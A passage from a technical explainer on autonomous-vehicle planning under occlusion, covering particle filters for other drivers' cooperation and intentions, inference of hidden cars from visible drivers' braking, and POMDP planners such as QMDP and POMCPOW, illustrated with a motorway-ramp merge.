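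| How the ego vehicle treated the other driver | Hard braking, cooperative driver | Hard braking, uncooperative driver |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated $c$ with the filter | 0% | 0% |
| Always assumed $c = 0$ | 0% | 0% |
| Always assumed $c = 1$ | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| Simple driver model with random noise | 4.0% | 100% |

In the last row, a noisy version of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the ego vehicle itself and did not account for whether the other driver would cooperate.

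The result shows that wrongly assuming cooperation is dangerous, but it shows no safety gain from estimating $c$, because always assuming no cooperation was just as safe. The pessimistic planner was also no slower. It accelerated into the gap ahead of the other car, and when the other driver was cooperative, it merged sooner than the planner that used the filter. Even with no hard braking in 250 trials, the true rate of hard braking could be as high as about 1.2%.

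The filter is more likely to help where the ego vehicle can enter only if the other driver holds back. On the ramp, the truck may prevent the ego vehicle from accelerating into the space ahead. A planner that always assumed the driver behind would keep going would then wait, perhaps until it ran out of ramp, while one that detected a yielding driver could merge. These simulations did not include such a case.

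The conditions also made estimation easier. The filter received the other car's true position at every step, with no sensor error or occlusion. The simulated driver's cooperation level never changed, and he followed the same model that the filter assumed. Real drivers fit the model less well, and they are not all at one extreme of cooperation or the other. Kruse and colleagues listed uncertainty about position and drivers who change their behaviour as future work.

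### One filter for each intention

A single cooperation level cannot describe a driver who may also change lanes. *BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), a city-driving planner first released as Hi-Drive, splits the hidden state into two levels. The upper level is the driver's intention, which can be to follow the lane, move left or move right. The lower level is the driving style, which affects how the driver carries out that intention. For a driver following the lane, the style is their preferred speed. For one changing lanes, it is how far ahead they aim when steering, and cautious drivers aim further ahead.

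The planner runs a separate particle filter for each possible intention of each nearby car. The particles within a filter share that intention but differ in driving style and in the car's position and speed. The planner then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each intention according to how well its particles, on average, predicted the latest measurement.

Suppose a car drifts slowly towards the lane line. Lane following doesn't explain the drift at any preferred speed, but a cautious lane change explains it well, so the probability of a lane change rises.

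A single filter can lose all its lane-change particles after a run of misleading measurements. Here each intention has its own filter, so the lane-change filter keeps its full set of particles however unlikely a lane change becomes.

Jin and colleagues tested the whole planner in simulations built from recorded city traffic. In 1,118 ordinary scenes from nuPlan, a large driving dataset, it had a collision rate of 0.81%, compared with 2.15% for a leading planner that used machine learning. In 272 harder scenes, the rates were 4.41% and 4.78%, a difference of one scene. In 100 longer scenes from Shanghai, the planner had no collisions, while a version that planned only for the most likely behaviour collided in 2% of runs.

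The Shanghai comparison supports considering several possible behaviours, but it doesn't show how accurate the filter's probabilities were. The planner also received noisy measurements of the surrounding cars, so none were hidden from it. The model treats each driver's intention and style as constant, as the cooperation filter does.

### What the other driver can see

Because a driver cannot yield to a car he hasn't seen, a filter also has to allow for what he can see.

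Suppose that half of all drivers are willing to yield, and that this driver has a 40% chance of having seen the ego vehicle. A willing driver who has seen it holds a steady speed 10% of the time, and any other driver does so 90% of the time. The planner then observes a steady speed. If it assumes that the driver has seen the ego vehicle, the probability that he is willing drops from 50% to 10%. If it allows for the 60% chance that he hasn't, the probability drops only to about 39%. He may still make room once he comes out from behind the truck.

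*Joint Belief and Intent Prediction for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hamlet and Crane, 2015) uses a particle filter in which each particle contains the other driver's intention and where he thinks the ego vehicle is, if he is aware of it at all. A line-of-sight calculation determines whether he could see it. If he could, he notices it with a fixed probability at each time step. The paper sets this probability at 5% per tenth of a second, which gives him about a 40% chance of noticing it within the first second.

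In a simulated T-intersection, the ego vehicle was driving at 48 km/h and had the right of way. Another car waited at a stop sign to turn either left into its path or right. The filter had to predict whether the driver would yield, turn right or pull out in front. He pulled out in 417 of 1,000 runs, and the filter predicted every case. It also raised 13 false alarms in the 347 runs in which he yielded. In those 13 cases, he noticed the ego vehicle and braked at the last moment. The ego vehicle avoided 98% of the collisions by braking early, compared with 47% for a planner that reacted only once the other car entered its lane.

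The difference is large, but the simulated driver followed the filter's own model, including the 5% chance of noticing. The test description also includes nothing that blocked the view between the two cars. The test shows more about the value of predicting that a driver hasn't looked than about how to handle an occlusion.

*Deadlock-Free Planner for Occluded Intersections Using Estimated Visibility of Hidden Vehicles* (Narksri, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2021) deals with cars that the ego vehicle has never seen and aims to prevent overcautious stopping at blind intersections. Narksri's Nagoya University dissertation, *Occlusion-aware speed and road position planning for autonomous vehicles* (2022), sets out the method in detail. Each particle is a possible hidden car with a distance, a speed, an acceleration and a flag for whether its driver is aware of the ego vehicle. The flag switches on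 once the ego vehicle has been visible from the particle's position for 2.3 seconds.

This works because a driver on the crossing road could see the simulated car's front bumper before the car's sensor, which sat 2 metres behind it, could detect him. In the model, he approaches at 8.3 metres per second. Once he is aware of the car, he stops if he can do so by braking at no more than 1.5 metres per second squared, which takes about 23 metres. If he is closer than that, he only slows down.

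In a simulated crossing of two roads 5 metres wide, one planner assumed that phantom vehicles would keep their speed, and it waited until the trial timed out after 20 seconds. With the awareness flag, the ego vehicle stopped at the corner, waited a few seconds while the particles changed to yielding, and crossed. When the roads were 15 metres wide and the view was better, both planners drove the same way, without stopping.

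To build the model, Narksri recorded 18 drivers making 232 crossings of blind intersections in a residential area. The speed records fell into three groups, in which drivers kept their speed, slowed a little or slowed sharply. The data support these three behaviours, but Narksri also assumed, without evidence from the data, that drivers switch between them because they have seen a waiting car. The ego vehicle relies on this assumption when it drives out. If a hidden driver is looking at his phone, all the particles may represent a car that has yielded when the real car has not.

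Neither study tested a merge. On the ramp, the planner could use the same kind of flag to judge whether the driver behind the truck has had a chance to react. But the reaction delay after the car becomes visible would have to be measured again, because a motorway driver has to notice a car beside or slightly ahead rather than one waiting at a corner.

### Estimating lane changes with missing data

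On the ramp, the planner also has to predict whether a driver in the far lane will move in behind the truck. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, August 2026) tested how well a filter can make this kind of prediction when some of its measurements are missing. It used highD, the collection of German motorway recordings that the speed-bound studies also used.

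The filter by Kılınç and colleagues distinguishes only three intentions: keeping the lane, moving left, or moving right within a set time. With so few possibilities, it can compute the sum in Bayes' rule exactly, without particles. The sum includes the probability that an intention changes from one video frame to the next, which they took from the recordings. The driver models in the cooperation filter and BoT-Drive leave out such changes.

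The measurements were the car's forward and sideways speed and acceleration, and the distances and relative speeds of up to six neighbours. The original recordings came from a drone, so the view was almost complete. To imitate sensor failures and occlusion, Kılınç and colleagues deleted neighbours at random, either frame by frame or in gaps that lasted a second on average. They compared ways of filling in the missing data when predicting lane changes up to 4 seconds ahead. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the three intentions.

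| Neighbour data missing | Decision trees, last known value kept | Decision trees, missing car treated as absent | Gaussian mixture, missing values left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| 40% | 94.4% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 92.0% | 92.2% |

For the decision trees, treating an unseen neighbour as absent reduced accuracy more than keeping its last known measurements. The Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, can leave a missing value out of the calculation. Its accuracy rose as more data went missing because it performs poorly with 16 measurements at once. With only the four measurements of the car's own motion, it was still 91.0% accurate.

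So the neighbours contributed little in this test, and losing them did not challenge the model much. Hiding the target car is closer to the ramp scene. When the target car's motion was also missing, the Gaussian mixture was right about 65% of the time with little or no memory and about 85% with at least 3.2 seconds of memory, compared with 33% for guessing. Memory therefore helps most when the target car disappears, but the gaps in this test were random and mostly short. A truck can hide a car for much longer, and is more likely to do so in some positions than in others.

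The test also compared the predicted probabilities with how often drivers actually changed lanes. The decision trees' probability of a lane change was off by 5.6 percentage points on average, and a correction learned from separate data reduced this to 2.2 points. Before the correction, the errors were largest for predictions between about 20% and 40%, where drivers changed lanes much more often than predicted. A planner that relied on those predictions would have underestimated the chance of a car moving into the gap.

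Those results come from a test set with equal numbers of drivers keeping their lane, moving left and moving right. Real traffic contains far fewer lane changes. The trees that kept the last known value correctly recognised 98.3% of drivers who kept their lane and about 93% of those who changed. If only one moment in fifty came before a lane change, nearly half of the filter's lane-change warnings would be false. The filter also starts by giving each intention a probability of one third, which matches the test set better than it matches motorway traffic.

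The filter's estimates changed about a third less often than those of decision trees that used a stack of recent frames, with similar accuracy. The filter took less than a tenth of a millisecond per frame on a laptop. Kılınç and colleagues do not claim that it is better than the best existing methods in general, and they have not yet tested it in a car.

### Lost hypotheses

A particle filter can permanently lose the correct estimate of a driver's intention, because resampling only copies existing particles. With 100 particles, about 20 start above 0.8, the threshold for yielding. If the driver is cooperative but each of the first four measurements happens to favour not yielding by 3.08 to 1, the expected number above the threshold falls to 0.3, so probably none are left. Using more particles makes this less likely but takes more computing time.

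The small noise in the cooperation filter partly remedies this problem. A particle at 0.75 can drift back above 0.8 in two steps, and resampling then copies it if the measurements support it. This works because $c$ can change gradually, but there is no intermediate value between keeping a lane and leaving it, so such noise cannot restore a lost lane-change hypothesis. Running a separate filter for each intention or adding some new particles at every resampling solves this.

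### Traits that look the same

The worked example ends with a 95.7% probability that $c$ is above 0.8. The filter cannot determine how far above, because drivers with cooperation levels of 0.85 and 1 behave identically as long as the ratio of the two arrival times is 0.8. In Kruse and colleagues' simulations, the estimates likewise moved quickly towards the right end of the scale but did not settle on the true value.

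It makes no difference to the next prediction if nothing changes. But suppose the ego vehicle slows slightly, so that the ratio rises to 0.9. Only drivers with $c$ above 0.9 still yield. If the remaining particles are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the probability of yielding falls from 95.7% to about 48%. A planner that had recorded only that "this driver yields" would miss this drop. The earlier probability was above the 95% threshold that Zheng and colleagues suggest for treating an outcome as settled, but the ego vehicle's own braking would make the outcome uncertain again.

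The ratio can also change without braking. If both cars hold their speed, arrival times of 4 and 5 seconds become 1 and 2 seconds after three seconds, and the dividing line drops from 0.8 to 0.5. A driver with a cooperation level of 0.6 would ignore the ego vehicle at first and yield later, even though his cooperation level has not changed.

Some situations provide no evidence about cooperation. If the ego vehicle would reach the merge point second, the model predicts the same behaviour for cooperative and uncooperative drivers. The same is true if the driver is braking for a slow car just ahead, since he would slow down anyway. To tell these drivers apart, the planner needs a situation in which they would act differently, and it can sometimes create one. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), for example, the ego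 vehicle makes a probing move during a lane merge and uses the driver's response to update its belief about whether he is aggressive, neutral or cooperative.

### Changes of mind

A filter that treats the intention as fixed responds slowly when a driver changes his mind. Suppose the probability of yielding starts at 20%, ten measurements each favour yielding by 3.08 to 1, and the driver then decides not to yield. The filter's estimate falls below 50% only after nine equally strong measurements in the other direction. At one measurement a second, that takes nine seconds, and the merge would be long over by then.

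If the filter assumes a 2% chance that the driver changes his intention between one measurement and the next, its belief that he is yielding levels off at about 99%, however long he goes on yielding. Three contrary measurements are then enough to bring that belief below 50%. If the assumed chance of switching is too high, ordinary measurement noise will look like a change of intention.

The noise in the cooperation filter also lets the estimate move, but by at most 0.05 per step. A particle needs at least 12 steps to move from 0.9 to 0.3, so the filter can follow a gradual change better than a sudden one.

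*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-layer particle filter for drivers who repeatedly meet the same automated car as it merges. The faster layer represents how the driver currently weighs making progress against avoiding a collision. The slower layer represents whether the driver has come to see the automated car as assertive or defensive. A driver who expects the automated car to give way will tend to push ahead.

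Particles in the slow layer normally drift a little at each step, but each has a small probability of jumping to a new random value. The fast layer adds some new particles whenever it resamples, so that unlikely strategies remain available if the driver suddenly adopts one. The filter also blends new weights with old ones so that a single weak measurement cannot eliminate a hypothesis.

Mun and colleagues tested a controller with this filter in simulated merges, in a study with human participants and on real vehicles. It performed about as well as controllers that keep drivers yielding by being unpredictable, and participants trusted it significantly more. These results are for the whole controller, so they don't show how quickly the filter detects a driver who changes his mind. The filter also assumes that the positions of both cars are fully visible. If a truck hid the other car when its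 driver changed his mind, random jumps and fresh particles would keep the new intention among the possibilities, but the filter would have no measurement to make that intention more probable until the car reappeared.

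## Inferring a hidden car from visible drivers

A driver who brakes on an apparently clear road may be reacting to something the ego vehicle cannot see. The driver's motion can therefore serve as evidence about the hidden space, much like a sensor reading. Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues built this idea into robots' maps of their surroundings in *People as Sensors* (2017), and most later work on the subject starts from that paper.

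### How much a braking driver reveals

Drivers also brake for reasons unrelated to a hidden car. Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026), in *Don't double it*, mention congestion ahead and a parking space the driver has just noticed. On a motorway, a driver may slow for an exit or a lower speed limit, or because he is following too closely. By Bayes' rule, the more common these other causes are, the weaker braking is as evidence of a hidden car.

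Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hidden car is moving into a visible driver's path, and that 80% of drivers would brake for it. If 2% of drivers would brake here without a hidden car, seeing the driver brake raises the chance of one to 82%. If 10% would, the chance rises to 47%, and if 40% would, as they might just before an exit, it rises only to 18%. The planner therefore needs an estimate of how often drivers brake here for other reasons, and that rate varies along the road.

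Afolabi and colleagues measured something similar for pedestrians hidden by a car in the next lane. They used 346 video clips of real crosswalk scenes to learn how drivers' actions relate to where pedestrians are. Without evidence from the driver, the model assigned a probability of 6.4% to the pedestrian's true position. That rose to 25.7% if the driver had stopped, but only to 8.0% if the driver was slowing down. When the driver was moving fast, it fell to 0.2%, so the model favored the wrong positions. They point out that the clips contained few fast-moving drivers and that constant speed reveals little without more context.

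### One behaviour, several hidden scenes

A driver holding a steady speed may have an empty road ahead or be following another car at the same speed. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained to represent such alternatives separately. From one second of a driver's motion, the network produces several possible maps of the 20-by-30-metre area ahead of the driver, each with a probability. For one driver at constant speed, it assigned almost equal probabilities to an open lane and to traffic ahead.

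On recordings of real traffic at an intersection without traffic lights, the network's most likely map was right for 60% of the one-metre squares, compared with 47% for Afolabi and colleagues' method. The best of the network's three most likely maps was right for 76%.

Itkina and colleagues then combined the maps from all the visible drivers to fill in the area hidden from the ego vehicle. In one scene, four drivers had stopped to let a hidden car pass, and together they gave strong evidence that the space was occupied. The combined map was right for 72% of the hidden squares, compared with 68% for the older method. But it was right for only 66% of the squares that were occupied, compared with 83% for the older method. The older method erred towards labelling space as occupied, which is safer than labelling occupied space as free.

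Combining evidence from several drivers also risks counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose four drivers brake, and each is twice as likely to brake if there is a hidden car as if there isn't. If they react independently, a 10% chance of a hidden car rises to 64%. But in a line of motorway traffic, the second driver usually brakes because the first did. If the last three are only following the leader, their braking adds no evidence, and the chance rises only to 18%.

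### Inferring the goal and the hidden car together

Why a driver brakes depends on where he is going. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes a driver who stops at a junction and leaves a gap in front of him. He is waiting for an oncoming car to pass so that he can turn, but he has forgotten to signal, and a building hides the oncoming car from the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle might therefore infer that he is letting it in.

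Their algorithm, Goal and Occluded Factor Inference (GOFI), considers every combination of a goal $g$ and a set of hidden objects $z$. For each one, it works out the cheapest way the driver could have reached the goal, at cost $c^*$, where delay and discomfort count as costs. It then works out the cost $c^+$ of what he has actually done so far followed by the cheapest way to finish. The more he has wasted, the less likely the combination:

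$$P(g, z \mid \text{motion}) \propto e^{-\beta\,(c^+ - c^*)}\,P(g)\,P(z)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strictly the algorithm expects drivers to be efficient.

Suppose that a truck slows down shortly before a motorway exit. Beforehand, it was equally likely to leave or stay on, and there was a 10% chance of a hidden car moving in ahead of it. Slowing makes sense if the truck is leaving or the car is there. Otherwise, it carries a penalty of 3, which with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the probability of slowing by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. The chance of a hidden car then rises only to 17%, because the truck may be braking for the exit. An algorithm that ignored hidden cars would assign a 95% probability to the truck leaving. With no exit nearby, the same braking would raise the chance of a hidden car to 69%.

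Hanna and colleagues tested GOFI in four simulated scenes, each with one visible driver and one hidden pedestrian or car. In one scene, the visible driver changed lanes to pass a stopped car that the ego vehicle could not see. GOFI led to fewer collisions than a method that inferred only goals, which inferred the wrong goal in one scene. In three scenes, they also let the ego vehicle eventually see the hidden object. GOFI then avoided every collision, but the goals-only method sometimes still collided because it replanned only once a second and detected the danger too late.

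In another version of the lane-change scene, there was no stopped car and the driver changed lanes in order to turn. GOFI's probability of a hidden obstacle rose when he changed lanes, then returned to the original 10% as he went on to turn. It did not fall below 10%, because a driver who plans to turn would behave the same with or without an obstacle further along the lane he left.

GOFI needs the possible places of a hidden object as input. It computes two plans for each combination of a goal and a set of occupied places, so five possible places and three goals already require 192 plans.

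*Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) avoids this planning by using small decision trees, which estimate a driver's goal from features such as the car's speed and its angle in the lane. The trees check whether the view of, for example, the oncoming lane is blocked, and use the speed of an oncoming car only if that view is clear. They do not estimate whether a hidden car exists. The data came from drone recordings of 11 junctions and roundabouts, with computed blind areas. An estimate took 26 milliseconds on average, and the trees did almost as well as a version with no blocked views. A neural network was more accurate overall, but it had too many parameters for anyone to prove how it would behave.

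Such proofs are possible with the trees. One showed that at a junction with two possible goals, blocking the view of the oncoming lane never makes the trees' prediction of the driver's goal more certain. Another attempted proof failed. It was meant to show that if a driver has stopped at a junction, the trees assign a higher probability to a turn across the oncoming lane when that lane is hidden than when it is visibly empty. The proof software found a counterexample with a stationary car 8.5 metres in front of the driver, which would explain the stop whatever was in the oncoming lane.

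### Working backwards from a game

In a merge, the hidden driver also reacts to the visible driver, whereas the methods so far treat the hidden car as a fixed cause of the visible driver's behaviour. *Inferring Occluded Agent Behavior in Dynamic Games from Noise Corrupted Observations* (Qiu and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) models all the drivers, visible and hidden, as players in a game. Each driver wants to make progress, keep away from the others and avoid strong acceleration, though drivers weigh these aims differently. The model assumes that the drivers are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by changing only their own trajectory.

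The estimator runs this game backwards. It looks for the weights $w$ and trajectories $x$ of all the drivers that best match the measured positions of the visible ones:

$$\min_{w,\,x}\ \frac{1}{|V|\,T}\sum_{k}\sum_{j \in V}\left\lVert y_k^j - p_k^j\right\rVert^2 \quad \text{with } x \text{ a Nash equilibrium under } w$$

Here $V$ is the set of visible drivers, $T$ is the number of time steps, $y_k^j$ is the measured position of driver $j$ at step $k$, and $p_k^j$ is that driver's position in the trajectory under consideration. The sum leaves out hidden drivers because their positions are not measured, but they still affect it because the equilibrium condition links their motion to everyone else's. For example, a hidden car in a visible car's path can explain why the visible car slows down when no set of weights would explain it on an empty road.

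In the first of three simulated experiments, two visible drivers and one hidden driver moved around each other. The estimator recovered the hidden driver's trajectory, and it estimated the visible drivers' weights and trajectories better than a version that ignored the hidden driver. Leaving out one driver distorts the estimates for the others. For example, a driver who brakes for an unseen car seems unusually timid if the estimator omits that car. In a merge, the resulting estimates could wrongly suggest that he readily yields.

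The second experiment tested the planner, which prepares a contingency plan with one continuation if hidden cars exist and another if they do not. Groups of four, six or eight vehicles had to reach their goals, and some could not see each other at first. They kept further apart than they did with a planner that ignored unseen vehicles. The assumed probability that hidden vehicles existed had little effect on these distances, which increased more with the time until the hidden vehicles came into view.

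The third experiment combined the estimator and the planner at a road crossing. A car beside the ego vehicle slowed for two cars on the crossing road and hid them from the ego vehicle. The combined system's median closest distance to the initially hidden cars was 4.67 metres, compared with 3.70 metres for a planner that ignored them until they appeared. At the upper end of the reported results, the distances were almost equal, at 4.68 and 4.58 metres. The median error in the estimated positions of the hidden cars was 0.80 metres.

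This was a crossing, not a merge, and the model assumed two hidden cars. The estimator estimated their positions, but not whether any hidden cars were present or how many. The planner took the probability that they existed as an input. On the ramp, that probability is much of what needs to be estimated.

Different hidden cars can cause the same reaction in a visible driver, which makes it harder to estimate where the hidden car is and how fast it is moving. To avoid hitting a car 16 metres ahead that is 4 metres per second slower, a truck has to brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, ignoring reaction time and any safety gap. A car 36 metres ahead and 6 metres per second slower requires the same braking. The truck's motion at that moment therefore can't distinguish between the two cars, although assumptions about how hidden drivers behave can favour one of them.

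### Learned models of hidden traffic

Researchers can train a model on recorded traffic in which some cars are artificially hidden, instead of writing down a game or a cost function. Lange, Li and Kochenderfer (2023) did this in *Scene Informer*, using about 103,000 recorded driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They computed which road users would be out of the ego vehicle's sight and removed them from the model's input. The model places points in the hidden area and uses one second of visible traffic and a road map to estimate the probability that each point is occupied. It also predicts how a road user there would move over the next four seconds.

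When every vehicle blocked the view behind it, Scene Informer correctly labelled 80.5% of the occupied points and 72.8% of the free ones, compared with 66.7% and 55.0% for the network of Itkina and colleagues on the same data. The best of Scene Informer's seven predicted paths for a hidden road user ended 1.63 metres from the true position on average, compared with 4.00 metres for a version trained only to predict visible traffic.

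A model like this could do well by learning which parts of a road are usually busy. To check for this, Lange and colleagues changed only the motion of two visible road users at an intersection. When the new motion suggested that traffic was flowing the other way, the predicted probability that the middle of the hidden area was occupied went from low to high, and most of the predicted paths turned to follow the new flow. This is only one example, but it suggests that the model uses the behaviour of visible road users.

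The accuracy figures look much worse once false alarms are counted, because almost all the points in a hidden area are free. If one point in 160 is occupied, a model with Scene Informer's accuracy will raise more than 50 false alarms for every correct detection. Rothenhäusler and colleagues calculated that only 1.8% of the points Scene Informer marked as occupied really were. One cause was that training penalized a missed car far more than a duplicate prediction, so the model learned to cluster its predictions around a likely position.

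MatchInformer, the successor to Scene Informer, pairs each real road user with a single prediction during training and gives only a small penalty when that prediction is slightly off. The paper compares the two models using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for false alarms and is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. With every vehicle blocking the view and a tolerance of 2 metres, MatchInformer scored 0.28 and Scene Informer 0.18. This is a clear improvement, but both scores are much closer to random guessing than to perfect prediction. In one example scene, both models kept predicting a car that had passed out of sight but missed another that had never been visible. The scores don't measure how a planner would drive with these predictions, which the paper leaves to future work.

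Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, did test a planner, and they gave up predicting individual hidden cars. Their model estimates how risky each part of the planned route is. They trained it partly on artificial scenes in which hidden cars headed for a conflict with the ego vehicle. They compared planners on 100 recorded Waymo scenes:

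| Planner | Average minimum time to collision | Average number of frames with less than 3 seconds to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored hidden traffic | 3.59 s | 16.29 |
| Used Scene Informer's predictions | 4.32 s | 14.35 |
| Used the risk map | 7.72 s | 5.41 |

Scene Informer's predictions made only a small difference to the driving. The risk map did far better, even though it uses only the road map and the shape of the visible area, not other drivers' reactions. The planners could change only the ego vehicle's speed along a recorded path, and Jia and colleagues report no travel times, so part of the gain may come from driving more slowly.

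### When the truck brakes

On the ramp, the truck's braking could mean that a car from the far lane is cutting in ahead of it, which the ego vehicle would have difficulty seeing directly. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the ego vehicle has dropped back until its sensor is 15 metres behind the front of the cab. A car in the far lane can then be up to about 26 metres ahead of the cab and still be completely hidden. The truck driver sees the car start to move over and brakes before the ego vehicle has seen it.

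Once the car has moved into the truck's lane, however, its near side is visible past the front corner of the cab. A car that is cutting in should therefore appear within the few seconds that a lane change takes. If none appears, the estimated probability that one is there should fall quickly. The tracker's earlier observations may also have ruled out such a car already.

The truck's braking is the best evidence of a cut-in when nothing else explains it. It is weak evidence if the traffic ahead of the truck is also slowing, or if there is an exit or a speed limit sign nearby. The truck may also be losing speed because it is climbing a hill. Gentle reactions are hard to detect, since a truck that slows at 0.5 metres per second squared is only 1 metre behind its expected position after two seconds.

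The most misleading cause of a visible driver's braking is the ego vehicle itself. Afolabi and colleagues assumed that the visible driver was not reacting to the ego vehicle, which was reasonable for a car following in the next lane but is not for a car about to merge. At the start of the scene, the ego vehicle is level with the truck's cab, and the truck driver may brake to let it in ahead of him. If the ego vehicle accelerates to move in but the driver was braking for a hidden car, both cars will be heading for the same space.

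Suppose there is a 5% chance beforehand that a hidden car is about to cut in ahead of a truck, a 30% chance that there is no such car but the truck driver wants to let the ego vehicle in, and a 65% chance of neither. He would brake with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 5% in these three cases. Once he brakes, there is a 76% chance that he is offering the ego vehicle the space ahead and a 14% chance that a hidden car is about to take it. If the ego vehicle has already dropped back beside the trailer, braking would no longer help it merge ahead. If the chance that a courteous driver brakes therefore falls to 5%, braking implies a 49% chance of a cut-in.

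Even when the ego vehicle correctly infers a hidden car, the right maneuver depends on where that car is. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) includes two simulated junctions where the ego vehicle infers a hidden car from a visible driver's stop. In one, the hidden car is approaching on the main road, so the ego vehicle gives way. In the other, the hidden car is blocking the visible driver, who has left a gap, and the ego vehicle turns through the gap. In the ramp example, a car cutting in ahead of the truck is a reason not to merge there, but that car does not occupy the space behind the trailer.

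The truck driver's behaviour reveals little about that space, because he has hardly any reason to react to a car pulling in behind him. The next driver back in the right-hand lane is more informative. If he brakes while the road between him and the trailer looks clear, a car may be moving in from the far lane. But he may also be slowing because the truck is, or to make room for the ego vehicle, and if he is making room, his braking is a reason to go. Holding his speed is evidence that the space is empty only if he is close enough to need to brake for a car entering it. From 100 metres back, he could hold his speed even if a car were pulling in.

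## Choosing an action from a belief

The best action for the ego vehicle depends on how bad each possible mistake would be and on what further measurements could show, as well as on the belief. If there is a 70.3% chance that the driver behind the gap will yield, the best choice could therefore be to merge, to give up the gap or to wait for another measurement.

### Merge, give up or look again

Suppose merging has a penalty of 0 if the driver yields and 100 if he doesn't, because one of the cars then has to brake hard. Giving up the gap has a penalty of 10 either way. If the probability of yielding is $p$, the average penalty for merging is $100(1-p)$, which is below 10 only if $p$ is above 90%. At 70.3%, it is 29.7, so giving up the gap is better.

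Now suppose the ego vehicle can pay 1, in lost time and ramp, for an observation that settles the question. It will then either merge at no further cost or give up for 10:

$$1 + 0.703 \times 0 + 0.297 \times 10 = 3.97$$

Looking first has the lowest expected cost when the probability that the other driver will yield is between 10% and 98.9%. Below that range, giving up at once is better, and above it, merging at once is better. At 95.7%, merging at once has an expected cost of 4.3, compared with 1.43 for looking first.

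Real observations are less reliable. If the ego vehicle has time for only one observation and it is right 85% of the time, the average cost of looking first rises to 9.03, which is hardly better than giving up at once. About half of that cost comes from drivers who seem to yield but then do not.

### What QMDP leaves out

A full POMDP planner makes this kind of comparison for every action, including what it will know afterwards. QMDP is a cheaper approximation, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed in 1995. It starts from the easier problem in which nothing is hidden, and works out the value $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting with full knowledge from then on. It then averages these values over the belief:

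$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

QMDP accounts for current uncertainty but assumes that all of it will disappear after the next action, whatever that action is, so it never chooses an action for the information it would provide.

Suppose the truck hides the driver from the ego vehicle on the ramp. The ego vehicle can keep pace with the truck for a second, at a cost of 0.5, and learn nothing, or ease off to look past the trailer, at a cost of 1, and resolve the uncertainty. QMDP assigns a cost of 0.5 + 2.97 = 3.47 to keeping pace and 3.97 to looking, so the ego vehicle keeps pace. A second later its belief hasn't changed, so it makes the same choice again. If it has to give up after four seconds, its total cost is 12, more than if it had given up at the start. A full POMDP planner accounts for the uncertainty that remains after keeping pace. It assigns that option a cost of 0.5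 + 3.97 = 4.47, so the ego vehicle looks immediately.

The assumption does less harm when the other car is in plain view, because new measurements then arrive whatever the ego vehicle does. QMDP is still too optimistic about imprecise measurements, since it would value the 85% observation at 3.97 instead of 9.03.

### Searching a tree of possible futures

For a real merge, the planner estimates these averages by simulation. An online planner does this while the car is driving and only for the current belief, instead of preparing a policy for every possible belief in advance. The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats five steps:

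1. Sample a hidden state. The planner draws one complete guess about the scene from its belief, such as a car 15 metres behind the trailer with an uncooperative driver.
2. Pick an action, such as slowing down.
3. Simulate the result. The driver model moves all the cars forward by one step, which gives a reward and the observation that the sensors would make. If the truck would hide the car, the observation is "nothing there".
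4. Extend the tree. Each action has a branch for every observation that has followed it. The simulation moves down the matching branch and picks another action. When it reaches a new branch, the planner estimates the rest of the reward with a rollout, a quick simulated drive that often uses random actions.
5. Average the returns. The planner adds up the rewards along the path and updates the average for each action it tried.

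After hundreds or thousands of repetitions, the ego vehicle takes the first action with the best average result. The planner then updates its belief with the real measurement and starts again.

Information has value because the plan branches on what the planner observes. In the worked decision, the planner merges if the driver brakes and gives up the merge if he does not. An open-loop planner commits to one sequence of actions for all cases, so gathering information does not help it.

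In the second step, the planner has to divide its simulations between actions that look good and actions it has barely tried. A common rule picks the action with the highest value of

$$\bar Q(b,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(b)}{N(b,a)}}$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average return so far, $N(b)$ is the number of simulations that have reached this point in the tree, and $N(b,a)$ is how many of them took action $a$. With $c = 8$, after 100 simulations, an action tried 4 times gets a bonus of 8.6, and one tried 90 times gets 1.8. An action that looks bad after a few unlucky samples will therefore get another chance.

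### When no two observations match

Positions and speeds are continuous, so two simulated measurements almost never match exactly. Every simulation would then open a new branch, and the tree would grow wider without getting past its first layer. Each branch would also contain only one sampled state, so the simulated ego vehicle would act as if the true state were known after one step, which is the same flaw as in QMDP.

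Sunberg and Kochenderfer used an algorithm called POMCPOW, short for partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening. It adds a new observation branch to an action only while the number of existing branches, $|C|$, is small compared with the number of times $N$ that the search has tried the action:

$$|C| \le k N^{\alpha}$$

With the settings $k = 4.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, an action can have 6 branches after 10 tries, 8 after 100 and 9 after 1,000. While an action is at its limit, simulations follow its existing branches. POMCPOW adds each newly simulated state to the branch it enters, weighted by how likely that state was to produce the branch's observation.

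Each branch builds up its own small particle belief. In a branch where the other car has dropped back by a metre, yielding drivers have large weights and unyielding ones small weights, but both remain possible. The planner can therefore choose to observe again further down the tree. As of 2020, nobody had proved that POMCPOW converges to the best policy.

### Three lane changes in a kilometre

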